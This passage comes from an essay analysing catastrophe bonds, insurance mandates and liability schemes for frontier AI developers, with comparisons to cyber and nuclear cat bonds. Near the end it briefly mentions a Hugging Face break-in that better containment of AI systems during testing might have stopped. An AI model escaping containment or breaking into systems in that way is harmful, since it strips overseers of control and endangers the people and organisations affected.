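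Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI disasters could spread much further than in these scenarios, with one disaster making others more likely. A data call also estimates only the damage an attack would cause, not its probability. It could help regulators decide how much cover to require, but it is less useful for setting a bond's coupon, which depends mainly on the probability of an attack.

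### Evidence from cyber bonds

The closest existing market is for cyber catastrophe bonds. Cyberattacks resemble AI disasters in that they are man-made, the threat changes quickly, and a single event could affect thousands of companies. Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced* gives figures from the rating agency AM Best for cyber bonds sold under Rule 144A, the usual route for selling cat bonds to large institutions. The total outstanding grew from $785 million at the end of 2024 to $1.235 billion a year later.

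Investors charged a lot for the first cyber bonds. Two classes of bond that the insurer Beazley issued in 2024 had multiples of 10.5 and 11.3, counting the expected loss. Its next bond, for $300 million, had multiples of 5.1 to 8.5, still well above the 2025 average of 2.97 for property bonds. Reti and Weil's equivalent of 5 to 7 is therefore close to what cyber sponsors pay now that investors are familiar with the bonds, and a first AI bond could easily cost more. At a multiple of 11 and an expected loss of 2%, the coupon would be 22%, and $50 million would support only $227 million of collateral.

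AM Best thinks the fall in price may be due more to the sponsors' openness about their models and cyber business than to the risk becoming familiar. That supports Reti and Weil's view that disclosure would benefit AI developers.

Sales of cyber catastrophe bonds were uneven in 2026. As of September 7, nobody had sold a 144A cyber bond that year (Artemis, *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time*, 2026). Brittany Baker of CyberCube, a cyber risk modeling firm, blamed conditions in the wider insurance market and said there was still strong demand from investors. The reinsurer Hannover Re sold a private $35 million bond covering cloud outages (Artemis, *Q1 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report*, 2026). Beazley returned to the public market in late November, seeking at least $200 million (Evans, *Beazley returns with $200m target for fifth PoleStar Re cyber catastrophe bond*, 2026).

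No AI developer appears to have sponsored a cat bond for its own liability. Artemis lists 83 deals in the first half of 2026, none for this kind of risk. Some news about "AI" and cat bonds concerns data centers. ProgramBusiness' *Insurers Turn to Catastrophe Bonds to Expand Data Center Risk Coverage* (2026) describes brokers and insurers using the bonds because ordinary insurance can't keep up with the size of the new facilities. Such a bond might pay if a tornado destroyed a data center, but not if a model running there attacked a power grid.

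Reti and Weil argue that if AI bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, the failure would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators have assumed. It might, but an AI bond could also fail to sell because its trigger was vague, or because investors had no model they trusted or already owned too many AI shares. The cyber bond market went eight months without a public sale for reasons that had little to do with the danger of cyberattacks.

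Suppose someone thinks high and low risk are equally likely, and that a sale would fail 80% of the time if the risk is high and 60% of the time if it is low. After a failed sale, they should raise their estimate of the chance of high risk only from 50% to 57%. A successful sale would also be weak evidence of safety, since the bond might have sold well only because its trigger was so narrow.

### When AI shares fall too

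Investors like ordinary cat bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes have little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably cause AI shares to fall, so investors could lose money on their bonds and their shares at the same time. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks while they collect the coupon.

Hedging the bonds by betting against technology shares could be expensive. Suppose an investor holds $100 million of AI cat bonds and expects a triggering disaster to cut technology shares by 30%. To recover the $100 million, the investor would have to bet $333 million against those shares. If the shares instead rose by 10% in a year without a disaster, the bet would lose $33 million, more than twice the coupon of $10 million to $14 million. Options that pay only in a crash would limit the loss, but the investor would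 have to keep buying them. Most investors would probably hedge only part of the risk and demand a higher coupon for the rest.

Investors would not demand any extra return for the very worst disasters. Suppose the 2% annual risk includes a 0.1% chance of human extinction. After extinction, Treasury bills would be worth no more than the bond, so only the other 1.9% affects an investor's choice between them. If the chance of extinction rose to 1% and nothing else changed, a purely financial investor would have no reason to ask for a higher coupon. The same applies to any collapse that makes money worthless, so the bond's price can reflect only disasters after which financial markets still function.

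### How far would the money go?

The $350 million to $500 million of cover is the total for all five developers. If each sponsored its own bond, a $10 million premium would buy $71 million to $100 million of cover, much less than the $300 million of insurance that OpenAI reportedly already had in 2025. If they shared a single bond, one developer's disaster could use up the cover for all five.

Reti and Weil hope the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and growing investor confidence. At the same coupon, that would require about $500 million a year in premiums, or $100 million from each of the five. A market that size would be roughly two and a half to four times as large as the public cyber bond market at the end of 2025. But the whole cat bond market now exceeds $66 billion, according to *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026* (Evans,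 2026), so investors could probably find the money if they trusted the bonds. Brad Adderley, a lawyer who works on cat bonds, told Artemis that investors are buying more casualty risk, which includes liability.

Even $5 billion is small compared with the developers' resources. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November 2026 share offering, the Associated Press reported. A developer with that much money could pay for a $5 billion disaster itself, and the bonds would add little to what it could pay for a larger one. The bonds' main advantage is that the developer can't spend the collateral, while it may have spent the money from a share sale long before any victim wins in court.

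The bonds would cover a much smaller share of losses from the largest disasters. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion. Bonds worth $500 million would cover about 0.003% of that, and $5 billion would cover 0.03%. Even the collateral in every cat bond in the world would cover only 0.4%. Trout suggests that commercial insurers could cover most or all of a loss of around $20 billion, and Weil accepts that no private pool of capital could cover one as large as the pandemic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its potential risks exceed the insurance industry itself, according to *Anthropic’s IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is “a signal”* (Sellers, 2026).

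### Who could bear the rest?

Friedman proposes "shared residual liability", which would make other AI developers pay when one of them causes a disaster and can't cover the damages. If a developer owed $500 billion and could pay only $100 billion, its competitors would owe the remaining $400 billion. Each competitor's share would depend on its riskiness, which regulators could estimate from computing power, model size and AI revenue. Developers would therefore have a financial reason to watch one another and share safety techniques. They might also set up a mutual insurer, as large US law firms have done. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would enforce safety standards.

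A developer might become less careful if it expected its competitors to pay. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the developer spend all its own money first. But a disaster bad enough to bankrupt one AI company would probably reduce the value of all of them, so the competitors might have much less to contribute. The scheme also works only if courts find the first developer liable, since otherwise there would be no debt to share.

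The government could cover the next layer of losses. In the terrorism program, insurers first pay a deductible, and the government covers most of the losses above a threshold. If total losses stay below a legal limit, the government must recover some or all of its spending through surcharges on later premiums. The program caps total payments at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of a $16 trillion loss, though Congress could set a higher cap for AI. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop for AI losses that hit many insured companies at once. Taxpayers would then carry much of the risk, so the effect on developers would depend on how much the government charged them in advance.

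Trout would base the scheme on that advance charge. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power to train a model would have to pay the government a fee, and the government would indemnify the developer against disasters. An agency would estimate the damage from each type of disaster, and a regular survey of experts and developers would be used to estimate the probabilities. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. Each developer's fee could be calculated without its own answers. Some of the revenue would pay for safety research.

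Even if the survey reveals what experts honestly believe, their consensus could be wrong, making the fee far too high or too low. The fee could also be much larger than a cat bond premium. If the survey put the chance of a $16 trillion disaster from one training run at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk alone would be $1.6 billion, or 160 times the $10 million a year that Reti and Weil have in mind. Trout concedes that no government could compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe. But the developer would pay before training the model, so the fee, unlike the price of a bond, could include a charge for the risk of extinction.

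## Would the bonds make AI developers more careful?

In AI Frontiers, Reti and Weil consider preventing disasters at least as important as paying for them. To give developers a reason to be careful, they would have each developer pay investors a coupon equal to a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its score in the Catastrophic Risk Index (CRI).

### The Catastrophic Risk Index

The CRI would be an independent score of a developer's safety practices and operational controls. Developers would have to publish technical and operational measures of their risk and submit to outside audits. Parts of this system already exist. The research organizations METR and Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have developed tests for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably a model behaves as intended. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute works on auditing developers.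 Reti and Weil suggest that an industry consortium or a standards authority could combine the results into a single public index. They expect the first bonds to be small and individually negotiated while the scoring method is being developed.

Reti and Weil don't say how large the surcharge would be. On $100 million of cover, a two-point surcharge would cost $2 million a year. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, about $185 million a day, the company would take in the year's surcharge in about 16 minutes. If an extra week of safety testing cost it even 1% of a week's revenue, or $13 million, that would be more than six years of the surcharge. A poor score might do more damage by putting off customers or attracting regulators, but a published score could do that without a bond.

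The surcharge might not change what a developer pays when it first sells a bond. Suppose investors want a 12% coupon from a particular developer. If the index adds a two-point surcharge, they will accept a base rate of 10%, and if it adds nothing, they will ask for 12%. The developer pays 12% either way, unless investors learn something new from the index. The surcharge would matter more after the sale, because it could rise or fall as the developer's practices changed.

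### How cover changes the incentive

The bond also weakens a developer's existing incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a $500 million disaster, which it could afford to pay for. Without a bond, halving that chance would save it an average of $5 million a year. With $100 million of cover, it would pay only $400 million after a disaster, so the same precaution would save it $4 million a year, and the other $1 million would go to the investors. Only a lower coupon can make up for this moral hazard.

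If better safety practices removed a two-point surcharge, the developer would save another $2 million a year, for a total of $6 million. The bond would then make it slightly more careful than it would be with no cover. If the whole coupon fell with the risk, from 12% to 6%, the total saving would be $10 million. Investors charge several times their expected loss, so if the coupon tracked risk accurately, the developer would gain a lot from improving safety. But if investors didn't notice the improvement, the developer would save only the $4 million.

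The bond doesn't create moral hazard for disasters that cause far more harm than the developer can pay for, provided the payout goes to the victims. A developer that has $1 billion and causes $10 billion of harm loses everything it has, even after the bond pays $100 million. A coupon that tracked the risk would strengthen the developer's incentive to prevent such a disaster.

Steven Shavell's work on judgment-proof parties, which Trout draws on, shows why the effect of compulsory insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose the developer with $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing the $10 billion disaster. If it were uninsured, a precaution that halved the risk would save it an average of $5 million a year. If the law made it insure the full $10 billion and the premium matched the expected harm, the precaution would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million,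 so the developer would be willing to spend up to $50 million a year on it. But if the insurer couldn't see the precaution and charged $100 million regardless, the developer would save nothing by taking it, and compulsory insurance would have made the developer less careful than no insurance.

Shavell also considered requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. A developer could, for example, put $100 million of its own money in a trust for victims. The money would be as safe from other creditors as a bond's collateral, and the developer would bear the loss itself, so there would be no moral hazard. A company as rich as Anthropic might well find this cheaper than a 10% to 14% coupon. But there would be no outside investors to give an independent opinion of the developer's risk.

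### The nuclear precedent

The idea that bond investors could make a dangerous industry safer goes back to Tyran and Zweifel (1993), who applied it to nuclear power in *Environmental risk internalization through capital markets (ERICAM)*. As Eberl and Jus summarize the scheme in *Evaluating policies to attain the optimal exposure to nuclear risk*, nuclear companies would sell catastrophe bonds that covered accidents. The difference between a bond's interest rate and a safe rate would show how risky investors thought the company was. A company that took excessive risks would have to become safer, pay more or leave the business.

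How much more it would pay depends on the estimate of the risk. In *Private Arrangements to Cover Large-scale Liabilities*, Radetzki and Radetzki imagined $100 billion of bonds covering about 350 reactors in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They guessed in 2000 that the risk to bondholders would be worth about 0.017% to 0.17% of that sum a year, or $50,000 to $500,000 per reactor. A charge that small is appropriate if the risk is that small, but the AI surcharge would be small for a worse reason, because the bond would cover so little of the possible harm.

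Nuclear bonds large enough to cover the whole harm would be impossible to sell. Eberl and Jus, writing after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, calculated that $200 billion of cover for each of the world's 400 or so plants would require $80 trillion. They instead propose a compulsory bond of about $100 million per plant. A regulator would estimate the probability of an accident from the bond's interest rate, then multiply it by the potential damage above the bond's amount to set a fee. The company would pay this fee to the government, which would cover the remaining damage.

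The same method could turn a small AI bond into a serious incentive. If the bond implied a 2% annual chance of a $200 billion disaster, the fee would be about $4 billion a year. But the regulator would have to separate the probability from the extra return that investors demand for bearing the risk. If it mistook a 12% coupon for a 12% probability, it would charge $24 billion a year. The bond would also have to pay out only after disasters of roughly $200 billion, because the regulator could infer little about the chance of one that large from a bond that paid out after a $100 million accident.

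### Who would check the developer?

A surcharge can reward safety only if the assessor scores developers honestly. In his July 2026 article, Weil criticizes plans to have AI developers certified by private organizations that the developers choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House that month, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, and Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five verifiers. Weil expects these organizations to become lenient because they depend on repeat business and developers can look for the most lenient one. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. A government could revoke the licenses of lenient verifiers, but to identify them it would need the expertise that it lacks and that private verifiers are meant to provide.

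Weil would have insurers assess the risk, since they lose money if they underestimate it. His main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing company. Fire insurers backed its forerunner in 1894 because they needed honest assessments of electrical equipment. An AI insurer could hire the same specialists as a certifier, but it would have to pay for their mistakes.

This criticism may also apply to the CRI. In January, Reti and Weil offered credit ratings as the model for it, and they didn't say who would choose or pay the auditors. If an industry consortium ran the index, developers would supervise their own scores. A standards authority would be more independent, unless it relied on audits that developers had commissioned.

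The separate proposal for AI risk bonds has more detailed safeguards. A neutral body would assign auditors in rotation from an approved pool, which deals well with Weil's worry that developers would shop for a good grade. Auditors could not sell consulting services to the companies they audit or accept fees that depend on the result, and they would have to disclose their funding. An oversight board would review some audits at random and penalize bias or incompetence. But auditors still wouldn't lose money if a system they had approved caused a disaster, and the board would need enough expertise to recognize a bad audit.

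Bondholders would lose money in a catastrophe, but they might not monitor developers closely. If 20 funds each hold $5 million of a bond whose true expected loss is 4% a year instead of 2%, each fund loses an extra $100,000 a year on average, which is too little to hire one good safety researcher. Together the funds would have $2 million a year at stake, so they would probably share the cost of an outside assessment or rely on the index.

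Bondholders would also have less power than an insurer. Weil expects insurers to renew their policies yearly, reassess a developer after a major new training run, and require repairs as a condition of cover. A three-year bond could outlast several generations of AI models. Its contract could give investors some of the same rights, but they would have to negotiate them before the sale. Once investors owned the bond, they would also benefit from a higher surcharge, so they would have reason to push for harsh scores while the developer pushed for lenient ones. Whoever runs the index would need to be independent of both.

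The most extreme disasters would bankrupt even Weil's insurers, so they have no more at stake in those disasters than a paid auditor. He therefore wants the law to make them disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums don't reflect. Bondholders similarly have no financial stake in harm beyond the collateral. Weil argues that many precautions against smaller harms also reduce the risk of extreme ones. Better containment of AI systems during testing, for instance, might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in and could also prevent a much worse incident.

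### The evidence from cyber insurance

Insurers don't always behave as Weil describes. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers had good reason to make their customers more secure but largely failed. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so insurers had little data. They judged a customer's security mainly through long questionnaires, which often didn't show whether the customer had set up its defenses properly. Inspecting customers more thoroughly risked driving them to competitors. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a customer's revenue or industry, so a company that invested in better security often paid no less.

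In some cases, insurance may have made it harder to learn from cyberattacks. The lawyers whom insurers provided after a breach sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case the information was used against the customer in court. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to have the same problems, and think that laws requiring companies to report risks and incidents would do more good.

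Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual questionnaires, and they commonly require protections such as multi-factor authentication. He also argues that crude prices can help. A premium based only on the size of a company's operations doesn't reward precautions, but it still discourages the company from expanding a dangerous activity. An AI bond would have this effect only if the required cover grew with the developer's activity.

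Trout's best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would occur about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the estimate in the latest government report was once every 20,000 years. He also cites studies in which insurance reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, though in some cases it seems to have increased smaller, more frequent pollution. This makes sense if insurers focus most on the risks that could cause them large losses. People in the industry say that insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

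Trout and his critics agree that insurance won't make AI safer without government help. Transparency rules would make it harder to hide evidence, and clearer liability rules would leave less to dispute. Trout would also require developers to insure, provided the mandate applied only to a few frontier developers and to specified catastrophes that insurers couldn't exclude. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer, and it couldn't use a "captive", an insurer it owns. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual insurer and supervise one another. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to cover them jointly.

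The first AI cat bonds would meet few of these conditions. At $71 million to $100 million per developer, they would be no larger than the roughly $100 million policies in Trout's example of a bad mandate. He thinks a limit that low would not lead insurers to set up an institution devoted to catastrophic AI risk, and it probably wouldn't lead bond investors to either. The condition about captives would be easier to meet, as long as the developer and its main backers were barred from buying the bonds.

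### Why would a developer buy one?

A developer with $1 billion has no financial reason to buy cover for the next $9 billion of harm. It would pay the coupon every year, but only the victims would benefit from the payout. Eberl and Jus conclude that, for this reason, nuclear companies would not sell cat bonds voluntarily. Radetzki and Radetzki thought that shareholders' fear of bankruptcy might create some demand, but probably not enough, and that a legal requirement appeared necessary. In his July article, Weil reached the same conclusion about insurance for the largest AI disasters.

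Developers might still buy some cover to reassure customers or to protect themselves from lawsuits they could afford to lose. But insurers told Trout that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at an annual price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. That is expensive, but less than the 10% to 14% that Reti and Weil expect a bond to cost. In a voluntary market, the developers with the worst scores could also avoid the surcharge by not selling a bond, so the CRI would have the least effect on the companies that most need to improve.

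A mandate would make every developer pay for some of the risk in advance, even if it expected to be bankrupt after a disaster. There is evidence that this can make companies more careful. Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of oil and gas drilling in Texas, which Trout cites, found that small producers did less environmental damage after the state made them carry insurance.

A mandate would also give investors a veto, since a developer that couldn't sell its bond couldn't operate. Weil thinks the system is working as intended if an AI company has to slow down because it can't afford a premium that reflects real danger. Trout worries more that AI development would stop simply because nobody was offering cover. His concern applies strongly to bonds, because investors can stay away for reasons unrelated to safety. A mandate would therefore need to allow other forms of cover, or include a public alternative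 for when the bond market closes.

### Liability and punitive damages

Requiring a bond would not make up for weak liability law. Weil and Arnold warn that if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause, the price of compulsory insurance will stop reflecting the risk. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that would use up its bond, but the bond pays only if a court finds the developer liable. If courts would do so in only a quarter of cases, investors would expect to lose 0.5% of their principal a year instead of 2%, so they would accept a lower coupon even though a disaster would be just as likely.

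The bonds' effect on developers also depends on the type of liability. Under a negligence rule, investors would want the developer to follow standard industry practice, because that would help it win in court, but they would have less reason to want it to do more. Under strict liability, investors would benefit less from good legal defenses and more from the developer preventing harm. A parametric trigger could tie the coupon to a measurable danger without any liability, but then the developer would have no legal reason to worry about harm beyond what the bond covers.

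A bond might not be able to cover the punitive damages that Weil wants courts to award after near misses. State laws differ, but courts in California and New York do not allow insurance to pay punitive damages, because they want the wrongdoer to bear the punishment. The SPV in a cat bond acts as an insurer, so a bond that reimbursed a developer for such an award would probably face the same objection.

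If the law did allow it, covering punitive damages would have the advantage of making bond investors charge for the risk of near misses that led to large awards, whereas they normally have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction. But investors could lose no more than the collateral. Holders of a $100 million bond would lose the same amount whether the award was $200 million or $20 billion, so the coupon would reflect how likely near misses were but not how terrible the catastrophe might have been.

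The awards could also use up the money meant for victims of an actual disaster. A $100 million bond would pay only 5% of the $2 billion in punitive damages in Weil's clinical trial example, and the developer would then have no cover if the same system caused a catastrophe the following year. A developer that can afford punitive damages should probably pay them itself, but one that can't would need far more than $100 million of compulsory cover before the threat of a $2 billion award had much effect on its coupon.
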